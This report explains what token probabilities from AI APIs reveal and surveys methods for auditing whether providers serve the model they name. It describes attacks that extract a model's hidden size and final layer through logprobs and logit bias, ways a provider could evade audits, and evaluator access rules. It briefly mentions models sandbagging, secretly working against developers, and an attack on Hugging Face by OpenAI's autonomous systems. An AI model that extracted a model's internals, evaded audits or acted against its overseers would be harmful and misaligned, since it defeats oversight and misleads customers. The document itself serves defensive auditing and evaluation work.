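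The top_p setting also limits what outsiders can learn by counting. At 0.99, the service samples only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 99%. If "yes" has a probability of 99.2% and "no" has 0.8%, "no" will never appear, however many samples an outsider takes. A count of zero is correct for someone who wants to know what users of this service will see, but wrong for someone studying the model itself, which would answer "no" about once in 125 replies without the cutoff.

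### Why logits give away a model's width

The last step inside a language model turns a list of numbers, the hidden vector, into logits. The length of this list is the model's hidden size, usually a few thousand. The vocabulary is much larger (about 100,000 tokens for GPT-4), so the final layer stretches a short list into a long one. It does this with a fixed matrix W that has one row per token:

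z = W h

Here h is the hidden vector and z is the list of logits. A tiny model might have a hidden size of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens, A to E. From the hidden vector (u, v), its final layer computes the logits A = u, B = v, C = u + v, D = u − v and E = 2u + v.

| Prompt | Hidden vector | A | B | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
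| Second | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Third | (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

An outsider with full-logit access sees the last five columns but not the hidden vectors. The third row is the second minus the first, and the logits for any other prompt will also be a weighted sum of the first two rows. If the five logits could vary freely, you'd expect to need five rows before every new row was a weighted sum of the earlier ones. The outsider can therefore conclude that the hidden size is 2. Geometrically, each row is a point in five-dimensional space, but all the points lie on one plane.

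You can also work out most of the final layer from patterns in the rows, such as C always being the sum of A and B. You can't work out all of it, because doubling every number in the hidden vectors and halving every number in W would leave the logits unchanged.

Logprobs work as well as logits here, once the outsider subtracts A's logprob from the others in each row. The number of tokens the outsider can see matters more. A table with 20 columns can't have more than 20 independent rows, so logprobs for the same 20 tokens can't reveal a hidden size of 2,048.

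This limit follows from the model's architecture and is exact up to rounding. The low rank that Golowich and colleagues found across many prompts and continuations is approximate and comes from training.

### What researchers recovered

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, first tried this on six open models whose hidden sizes they knew. For five of them, the estimate was off by at most one. For GPT-2 Small, they got 757 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions.

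Commercial services didn't return complete logits, but some returned the top few logprobs and let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. A large enough bias puts an otherwise unlisted token on the list, which let researchers work out the remaining logits. With OpenAI's approval, they recovered the final layer of two of its older models, ada and babbage, for under $20, and found that their hidden sizes were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden size of GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $200 and estimated that recovering its whole final layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries.

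Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta used the same structure in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) to estimate that GPT-3.5 Turbo has a hidden size of about 4,096.

The final layer is a small part of a large model. In Meta's LLaMA 65B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 and a hidden size of 8,192, the layer has about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. Nobody can run a copy of the model from the final layer alone, but the hidden size helps competitors estimate how large the whole model is.

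Carlini and colleagues told the companies about the attack before publishing, and they write that OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. OpenAI seems to have kept both features in some form, since its reference page still lists logprobs and logit bias as of November 2026. xAI lists logit bias as unsupported, and Anthropic ignores it.

Withholding logprobs doesn't fully prevent this leak either, because Carlini and colleagues also describe a version of the attack for services that offer the bias control without logprobs. A service that returns 20 logprobs but has no bias control gives an attacker too few tokens per prompt to find the hidden size this way.

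### Precision from 20 numbers

*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, ICLR 2026) shows that even the short list of logprobs from a single request reveals the number format in which the model computes its logits.

Computers round numbers to the nearest value a format allows. Between 16 and 32, the 32-bit format FP32 has more than eight million possible values, while the 16-bit format BF16 has only 128, spaced 0.125 apart. Suppose a model has three tokens, with BF16 logits of 20.125, 19.5 and 18.875. Their logprobs are −0.600, −1.225 and −1.850, and adding 20.725 to each brings all three back to values that BF16 allows. If the model computes its logits in FP32, a single shift is extremely unlikely to turn 20 logprobs into BF16 values.

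Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used FP32 logits, and that the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16. Gemini 2.0 used FP32. Lower precision generally makes a model cheaper to run, so competitors could learn a little about OpenAI's engineering from the logit format. The weights may be in a different format, so the finding doesn't show how OpenAI stores them.

### What companies have said

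OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give no reason for these limits in the documentation that describes them. The closest explanation comes from Carlini and colleagues, who say that OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response to the attack. They were in a position to know, at least about OpenAI, because it worked with them to confirm that the attack succeeded.

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, which Carlini and colleagues quote, cited competition and safety as reasons for disclosing nothing about the model's size or architecture. A model's hidden size is the kind of detail OpenAI was withholding, so the same policy could plausibly explain why it restricted logprobs, but OpenAI hasn't publicly said so.

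OpenAI has made a statement about copying only in relation to reasoning. Its interface lets developers carry a model's earlier reasoning forward in encrypted form. If they switch to a different model family or a less capable model, the service removes that reasoning. OpenAI describes this removal as one of its "safeguards against distillation", which means training one model on the outputs of another.

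### What outsiders infer

The same worry could apply to logprobs, because they make distillation more efficient. A student model learns to give each token the probability q(i) that the teacher gives it, p(i). If the student has the teacher's probabilities, each training step follows

Σ_i p(i) ∇ log q(i)

where ∇ log q(i) is the change in the student's weights that makes token i more likely. With text alone, the student gets only the one term for the token that the teacher happened to write. Averaged over many replies, the result is the same, but each reply teaches less. If the teacher gives "maybe" a probability of 9%, a single set of logprobs shows this exactly, while estimating it from text to within a tenth takes about 1,000 replies. So a company that withholds logprobs makes copying slower and more expensive, but can't prevent it.

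This motive seems weaker for reasoning models. The reasoning is probably the most valuable part to copy, and OpenAI already hides it. After reasoning, a model often gives a short answer a probability close to one, so the logprobs add little information beyond the text.

Logprobs might also expose the hidden reasoning, because next-token probabilities depend on the whole context, including parts the user can't see. Chauvin and colleagues cite *Language Model Inversion* (2023), in which Morris and colleagues recovered the tokens of a prompt from logprobs. Recovering reasoning would be much harder, since it can run to tens of thousands of tokens, but a company might still withhold logprobs to avoid the risk.

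Returning probabilities also takes engineering work. The model computes them anyway, so the extra computation is small, but including them makes replies much larger. If each entry takes 50 characters, 20 logprobs per token expand a 1,000-token reply from about 4,000 characters to roughly a million. The feature also has to work with every other feature. For example, when a service forces a reply into a fixed format, it rules out tokens that would break the format, and its developers have to decide whether the logprobs should describe the probabilities before or after those tokens are ruled out. The empty lists from GPT-5.1 suggest that such combinations cause trouble.

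One developer in the GPT-5 thread combines two of these explanations, claiming that OpenAI had been running a separate calculation to keep certain tokens out of the logprobs it returned, and guessing that the company eventually decided this wasn't worth the effort. Nothing in the thread supports this beyond the developer's impression.

### Is the secrecy worth what it costs outsiders?

Outsiders check models using the same probabilities that reveal design details. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta suggest treating this leak partly as a feature, since customers could use it to notice when a company changes a model. Chauvin and colleagues detect such changes from the logprobs of a single token and hope their results will lead users to demand logprobs from providers.

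Text-only access makes combining predictions less effective, though often only modestly. The loss is greater when measuring rare behaviour, but even a list of 20 tokens with their probabilities doesn't always help there.

Returning the top 20 logprobs without bias control looks like a reasonable compromise for models that answer without reasoning. It protects the final layer from the attack above and still lets outsiders merge short answers, probably with little loss of accuracy. The company would still reveal its number format, and distillation would become somewhat easier. Whether these drawbacks outweigh the benefits depends on how much of a competitor's progress comes from copying, which outsiders can't easily measure.

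With reasoning models, everyone has less at stake, because logprobs for the final answer alone tell copiers and evaluators little.

### What watching the services can't show about motives

Error messages can show when a change happened, but rarely why. OpenAI's strongest models are also its newest, and they always reason, so it is hard to tell which of these traits accounts for the missing logprobs. An outsider would see the same refusal whether a company feared copying, wanted to hide the reasoning or didn't want to maintain the feature. A company may also have had several reasons, or its reasons may have changed since it made the decision.

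OpenAI's instructions imply that GPT-6 Luna can return logprobs with reasoning off but not with reasoning on. If the same weights produce both kinds of answer, anyone who wanted to study the model's final layer could turn reasoning off. In that case, fear of leaking the model's design can't be the main reason for the restriction on Luna. It must have to do with reasoning itself, whether the concern is secrecy, copying or the difficulty of supporting both features together.

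xAI and Google don't offer even this much of a clue. xAI cut off every model from grok-4.20 onwards, and Google appears to have done the same with the whole Gemini 3 series, so there is no setting to compare on a single model.

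## Field tests of whether a service delivers the model it names

Outsiders can also use logprobs to check that a service is still running the model it names. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives likely reasons why a provider might change a model without telling anyone. A smaller model is cheaper to run, as is a quantised one, which stores its weights less precisely. A busy provider may also send requests to whichever version has spare capacity. Other changes are accidental. According to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse for weeks in 2025 before anyone noticed, and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

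If a provider swaps the model after an evaluator has tested it, the published results describe a system that the provider no longer serves.

Asking a model what it is does little to identify it. When Cai and colleagues asked models about their size or quantisation, fewer than 5% of the answers were right. When a system prompt described other companies' models as Meta's Llama, they usually answered that they were Llama.

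### Testing whether two distributions are equal

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the question into a statistical test. Let P(y | x) be the probability that a reference model gives reply y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the same probability for the service. The hypothesis to test is

P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every reply y and every test prompt x

The auditor collects replies from the service and from a reference, which can be a trusted copy of the model or the same service at an earlier date. The auditor then measures how much the replies differ and works out how often chance would produce a difference at least that large. A test's false-alarm rate is how often it flags a service that matches the reference, and its power is how often it flags one that doesn't. If the test flags nothing, the distributions may still differ by too little to detect with that many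 samples.

### Logprob tracking

In December 2025, Chauvin and colleagues introduced a test that needs one very short prompt and one token of output:

1. Send the prompt "x" ten times, asking each time for a single token and the logprobs of the most likely tokens.
2. Do the same again later, or with another service that claims to run the same model.
3. If a token is missing from one reply's list, fill in the lowest logprob on that list.
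4. Average each token's logprob over the ten requests in each set.
5. For each token, take the absolute difference between its two averages, then average these differences over all n tokens: S = (1/n) Σ_i |a_i − b_i|, where a_i and b_i are the two averages for token i.
6. Shuffle the 20 replies into two random sets of ten, compute S again, and repeat many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as it was for the real sets.

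The averaging is necessary because logprobs vary slightly even when the model and prompt stay the same. A service processes many users' requests together, and both the other requests in the batch and the hardware affect the result.

Suppose "Hello" has logprobs of −0.48, −0.50 and −0.52 in three June replies, and −0.58, −0.60 and −0.62 in three July replies. The averages differ by 0.10. There are 20 ways to split the six replies into two sets of three, and two of them (the real split and the same split with the months swapped) give a difference that large, so the p-value is 0.1. With ten replies per month, and every June logprob still higher than every July one, the p-value would be 2 in 184,756.

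Chauvin and colleagues compared this method with two text-based tests on 290 altered versions of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They made these versions by fine-tuning the models, removing some of their weights, or adding random noise. In the table, AUC (short for AUROC) measures how well each test distinguishes altered models from unaltered ones.

| Test | AUC (95% interval) | Cost of hourly monitoring per year |
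| --- | --- | --- |
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and assume one request per prompt each hour, so collecting ten new samples takes ten hours. The intervals for logprob tracking and the algebra questions overlap widely, so the difference in accuracy is uncertain, but the difference in cost is very large.

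Logprob tracking is also better at finding small changes. It reliably detected the removal of about one weight in 1,000, while the algebra questions required the removal of one in 16 and model equality testing required the removal of half. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weights. In one model, a single step of LoRA changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

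### What changed on 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then queried 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They had no record of when the models changed, so they used a strict rule. They compared each run of 24 hourly replies with the previous 24, and counted a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1 means that token probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, so the field study probably missed many changes as small as those the method detected in the laboratory.

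They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Fireworks had nine across its 14 endpoints, while OpenAI had none across 19. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure made up about a quarter of the monitoring time but had only three of the changes. The other 34 were on open-weight models. A host can alter how it runs these models even though the published weights, which might lead users to expect the most stability, don't change.

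The researchers had asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The study found abrupt shifts in the outputs of many endpoints, but in most cases nobody outside the companies knows why.

### Finding changes from text alone

If a service returns no logprobs, an auditor can look for prompts where a tiny change to the model greatly changes the output text.

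Suppose two tokens are tied as the most likely and the temperature is 0.01, so each appears half the time. If an update raises one token's logit by 0.05, that token now appears 99.3% of the time. At a temperature of 1, the same update would raise its share only from 50% to 51.2%.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues call such prompts border inputs. They find them by sending short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that get more than one answer. Exact ties for the most likely answer should almost never happen, but limited numerical precision and small variations between runs make them common enough in practice. They found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. To check for a change, they send each of five border inputs three times and compare the answers with 50 stored answers.

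On altered versions of nine open models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. The best earlier text-based method cost $67 a year and reached 0.88. Much of the gap in the table above therefore comes from how the text-based tests chose their prompts, not from the lack of logprobs.

The method needs a low temperature and a visible first word, and several of the newest closed models offer neither. It failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning.

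The researchers also monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice that Together AI had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, which has twice as many parameters.

### Comparing ordinary replies

Border inputs are good at detecting a change but don't show how different the model's normal answers have become. Model equality testing compares longer replies to prompts from a task the user cares about. In the standard version, the auditor collects ten replies of up to 50 tokens to each of 25 prompts, from both the reference and the service. For each pair of replies to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which both have the same token. The distance is

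average matches within the reference + average matches within the service − 2 × average matches between them

If two reference replies match in 12 positions on average, two service replies in 14, and a reference reply and a service reply in 11, the distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 11 = 4. If both sets came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. Shuffling the replies between the two sets, as in logprob tracking, shows how large a distance chance could produce.

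In simulations, this test detected quantised and watermarked models with a median power of 77.4%. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used it to compare 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models with the weights that Meta had published. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision model and the common 16-bit version, and 11 did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. According to the paper, he did the work in his Stanford role, and nobody shared the results with Together before publication.

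The test is worse at detecting 8-bit quantisation. In most of Cai and colleagues' experiments with smaller models, it flagged the 8-bit version about 5% of the time, no better than its false-alarm rate.

Sending the same prompts repeatedly also makes a test easier for a dishonest provider to recognise. The provider can then send the test requests to the real model and all others to a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that makes this harder by using real users' questions and sending each one only once.

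For each question, the auditor also generates 100 replies with a local copy of the claimed model. The local model then scores all 101 replies. At each position in a reply, it ranks the whole vocabulary from most to least likely and finds the rank of the token that the reply contains. The reply's score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so replies with many unlikely tokens score high. The service's reply then gets a position among the local ones:

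r = (local replies with a lower score + U × local replies with the same score) / 100

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the service runs the claimed model, r is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so over 100 questions about ten values of r should be above 0.9. If 30 are, the service is probably running something else. The full test checks whether all the values are spread evenly.

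Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests answered by a substitute model from none to all, and averaged their test's power over these shares. For a 4-bit version of Gemma, the average power was 0.39, compared with 0.21 for model equality testing. For the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, both tests stayed below 0.1. Hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules were much easier to detect, with an average power of 0.86 to 0.90.

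### Allowing for honest differences

Strict equality is often too demanding, because honest services may add system prompts, choose their own temperature or penalise repetition. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, ran model equality testing on 30 set-ups in which the service used the right model, most of them with an added role prompt or a different temperature. The test flagged 29. Where the settings had changed, the flags were correct, because the distributions did differ. But an auditor who treated every flag as evidence of a swapped model would have been wrong all 29 times.

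The choice of score determines what an audit checks. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) found that scores from a trained classifier test which model is answering, while likelihood scores test the exact configuration.

Fang and colleagues look for swapped models with questions about facts that are just common enough for the claimed model to answer consistently. Nearly every model answers correctly about common facts, and no model answers consistently about very obscure ones. Some questions between these extremes get the same answer every time from one model and different answers from others. For example, GPT-5.4 gives 126 °C as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. The answer doesn't have to be correct, because a mistake that a model reliably repeats can identify it just as well.

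The auditor asks the official service for such facts, asks about them again under varied settings, and keeps those with stable answers. The auditor then questions the official service once more to measure how often its answers differ from the stored ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, they differed on 4.3% of 681 questions. The auditor takes a cautious upper estimate of this rate and flags a service whose own rate is significantly higher. For Opus, the cut-off is around 8%.

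Among 16 commercial models, the test detected all 155 substitutions by a model of the same or a lower price tier, with no false alarms in 16 checks of a model against itself. It missed 13 of 85 substitutions by a model from a higher tier, probably because a stronger model can reproduce most of the same facts. When a budget model handled only some of the requests, two rounds of testing reached 95% power once its share reached 15% to 34%, depending on the pair of models.

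Fang and colleagues then audited relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. They flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms, though two of the seven were close to the cut-off. Six of the seven were advertised as Claude models.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used similar questions in *What the Middleman Delivers* to test 20 relays selling GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They flagged seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few relays, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). When they retested 35 relay-model pairs 11 to 18 days later, seven had gained or lost a flag, so one audit isn't enough to judge a relay.

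### API-TAIL

A provider could also save money by sending only a small share of requests to a cheaper model. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) designed *API-TAIL* for this case. They work for TokenRhythm Technologies, and their figures come from their own tests.

The method starts from the fact that honest settings, such as a higher temperature, affect all replies, while an occasional substitute makes only some replies look odd. For each reply, the auditor's own copy of the claimed model computes

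z(T) = Σ_t (s_t − H_t) / √(Σ_t σ_t²)

Here s_t is the surprisal of the token at position t, or its negative logprob at temperature T. H_t is the average surprisal of tokens sampled from the model at that position, and σ_t² is the variance of that surprisal. So z measures how many standard deviations more surprising a reply is than the model's own replies usually are.

In the earlier example, "yes", "no" and "maybe" have logits of 2, 1 and 0, so at T = 1 the expected surprisal is 0.83 and the variance is 0.42. Suppose these values hold at each of ten positions, and the reply contains "yes" three times, "no" three times and "maybe" four times. Its total surprisal is 15.1 against an expected 8.3, which gives a z of 3.3. At T = 2, where "maybe" is more likely, the same reply has a z of only 1.7.

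The auditor doesn't know the service's real temperature, so the program tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and picks the one that brings the sum of z over all replies closest to zero. This removes most of the shift that affects the whole batch. The program then counts the replies with z above 3.

To set the threshold, the auditor runs the local copy under 16 to 19 honest configurations, varying the temperature, repetition penalty, system prompt and precision. For each configuration, the auditor finds the number of replies standing out that honest batches exceed only 5% of the time, and uses the highest of these numbers as the threshold. In the experiments, the threshold was between 5 and 8 out of 200. At 10% substitution, about 20 of the 200 replies come from the substitute, so roughly a third or more of those have to stand out to exceed the threshold.

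Mei and colleagues tested the method on 26 honest endpoints serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B, and the false-alarm rate was at most 0.069 on each. To measure power, they mixed real replies from substitute models into replies from the claimed model. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. In the six Gemma settings, it ranged from 0.89 to 1.00. The table shows the other ten, where the claimed model was Qwen3.8-27B.

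| Substitute | Short replies | Long replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three weak results involve Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. The test never detected it when its replies were long and came from the developer's platform. Doubling the number of requests didn't help, and even at 25% substitution the power was only 0.07. The same model from another provider gave 0.69, so how a provider runs a substitute can determine whether the test detects it. A provider might save little by substituting the old release, which is the same size as the new one, but customers would still not get the model they paid for.

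### What each test needs for a closed model

API-TAIL uses only text from the service, but the auditor also needs full-logit access to the claimed model. The formula for z uses that model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position in the text, which another model may have written. Outsiders can get these probabilities only if the model's weights are public, so they can use API-TAIL to check a relay that sells Qwen or Gemma, but not one that sells Claude or GPT-6.

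An official service that returned the top 20 logprobs wouldn't solve this. When Mei and colleagues scored replies using only the 20 most likely tokens, the test's power didn't change on short replies, but it fell from 0.69 to 0.08 on long Qwen replies. The tokens that reveal a substitute are often ones to which the claimed model assigns very low probability.

The rank-based test has the same limit, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. The other tests can use a closed model's own outputs as the reference:

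| Test | What the tested service must return | Reference | Can an outsider use it for a closed model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logprob tracking | Top-k logprobs | Earlier logprobs, or the official service's | Only if the service returns logprobs |
| Border inputs | First word, at low temperature | Earlier answers from the same service | Yes, if the settings allow it |
| Model equality testing | Text | Replies from a trusted copy, the official service or an earlier date | Yes |
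| Rank-based test | Text | A local copy of the model | No |
| Knowledge-boundary questions | Text | The official service | Yes |
| API-TAIL | Text | A local copy of the model | No |

The developer of a closed model has its weights and could run any of these tests on relays. Checking the developer's own service is harder, because an outsider can compare its current outputs only with its earlier ones. This comparison can show that the model has changed, but not that it was the named model to begin with.

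Evaluators who test a model before release could avoid part of this problem by saving a few hundred of its replies and then using model equality testing to compare them with replies from the public service. They would need to use the same system prompt and sampling settings both times, or the test might detect a difference in those rather than in the model.

### A detected change is not a detected harm

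Even a correct flag shows only that the replies differ. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy on programming problems differed. Some changes may be improvements, as when a provider replaces a small model with a larger one.

Some of the differences these tests detect are trivial. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, model equality testing flagged Hugging Face's Mistral endpoint every time when the endpoint left out the space at the start of each reply. Once the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the endpoint only 21% of the time.

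A flag doesn't prove dishonesty either. API-TAIL flagged one Qwen endpoint in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones, but that provider openly documents that it adds its own system prompt. Wu and colleagues found five relays that reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. The relays might have added long hidden prompts, which could also change the answers, or just counted tokens differently.

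An evaluator has to rerun the safety tests to find out whether a change made a model less safe. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using logprob tracking to decide when to rerun them, because it is cheap enough to run every hour. The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence than an alarm, because a provider could recognise the prompt "x" and answer it with the old model, or send only some customers' requests to a different one.

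## Rules, proposals and agreements on what evaluators may see

Outsiders need tests like these because they see only what a service returns. Evaluators who work with the company can get more, including unreleased models, hidden reasoning and training records. European Union law now sets some terms for this access. Elsewhere, access depends mostly on voluntary pledges and private agreements.

### The EU Code of Practice

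The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate these models for "systemic risks", such as help with building biological weapons, and to reduce the risks they find. In July 2025 the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which describes one way to meet these requirements.

Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act, but they have to show their compliance in some other way.

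Appendix 3.4 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to give evaluation teams adequate access to the model, including activations, gradients and logits "as appropriate". The teams should also get information such as the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results. For most risks and methods, the Code treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate length of time for evaluation.

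Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators unless the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one already assessed, or they searched properly and found nobody qualified. After release, Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give outside evaluators access to the model's chains of thought and to the version with the fewest safety measures.

Charnock and colleagues explain that the Code allows for three standards of what counts as appropriate: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. Best practice means the techniques developers already accept as best, so it depends partly on what companies do now. If they all stopped giving evaluators logprobs, it would be harder to argue that best practice includes doing so.

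Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For this, it can request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or by other technical means. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and refusing the Commission access to a model is itself grounds for a fine. The Act leaves the details of these evaluations to implementing rules.

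These powers help the Commission and the experts it appoints. They don't entitle a university researcher or a safety organisation to see anything.

### Three levels of access

To make "appropriate" more concrete, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels in January 2026. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
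| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Text, raw chains of thought, training checkpoints, versions without safety training or filters | System prompt, outline of the training data, company statements about its own test results | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| 2 | Logprobs, control over sampling, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, scores from safety filters | Sampling settings, detailed descriptions of the company's test methods | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
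| 3 | All logits, activations and gradients; fine-tuning with the evaluator's own training objective; the filters themselves | Detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Models whose release depends on the results |

Logprobs therefore belong to Level 2 and full logits to Level 3. The boundary isn't firm, because another table in the same paper lists viewing logits among the grey-box methods, which otherwise belong to Level 2. The distinction also makes sense only if Level 2 covers logprobs for a limited number of tokens, because logprobs for the whole vocabulary are nearly as informative as logits.

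Level 1 is text-only access, but it gives evaluators much more than customers get. An evaluator who can read the raw reasoning can check whether a model that failed a dangerous task was unable to do it or was holding back. The evaluator can also test the model separately from its filters.

Charnock and colleagues match the three levels to the Code's three standards and consider Level 1 the minimum. So on their reading, a company could sometimes meet its commitments by showing evaluators only text, even though the Code names logits. They add that following best practice doesn't guarantee compliance, and that people can reasonably disagree about what the Code requires.

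Even Level 1 calls for 20 business days, which is more time than evaluators have usually had. Outside evaluators got about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so little time, they can run existing tests but usually can't design new ones or repeat those that failed. Logprobs could partly make up for a short evaluation, since they reduce the number of samples needed for a precise result.

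Charnock and colleagues consider Level 2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. They argue that it poses few serious security risks and that companies have already provided parts of it, including fine-tuning and control over sampling. Their example for logprobs is access that OpenAI offered in 2023. Ordinary customers could later get logprobs from GPT-4o too, so the public used to have this part of the "state of the art" access for evaluators.

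Level 3 was more speculative. As far as Charnock and colleagues could tell, no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model. They based the levels on public information, so they may have missed private arrangements.

### How much an audit can assure

In the same month, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a different scale, which grades audits by how much confidence they provide instead of what the auditor receives. At the lowest of its four levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly describe a particular system. At the highest, they can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important.

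Brundage and colleagues think the best current practice reaches only the lowest level. They recommend that level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second level as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The top two levels aren't yet feasible.

Their account of current practice helps explain this low starting point. Most outside assessments use public information and products that anyone can buy. When companies give deeper access, they negotiate a separate contract each time and rarely publish the terms. The contracts let companies influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluators may publish.

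Brundage and colleagues list model internals alongside training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews. This breadth makes sense for judging whether a company can be trusted, because an auditor can't tell from logits whether managers ignored a warning. An audit could therefore reach a high level of assurance on one claim without using probabilities.

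Some of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, evaluation organisations that later obtained this kind of access. They have a professional interest in more auditing and direct experience of what evaluators currently lack.

### METR at Anthropic

Before 2026, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests this late could not have caught that year's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

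METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, got earlier access in a pilot in February and March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it use their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought.

Anthropic went further in October, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, which publishes the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team has six members, who use Anthropic's equipment and offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have more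 limited rights to publish.

"Employee-like" access could include logprobs and activations, since some of Anthropic's own researchers must work with both. But employees in different jobs see different things, so the phrase alone doesn't guarantee either.

The first results show how much the right to redact matters. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free.

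METR concluded, with high uncertainty, that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement of the redacted evidence.

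### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. Each has a different task, according to the company's description, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Stated access |
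| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, conversations with researchers |
| Goodfire | Training runs, to monitor and debug them | Model internals |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Samples from checkpoints, and records of training, tests and monitoring |
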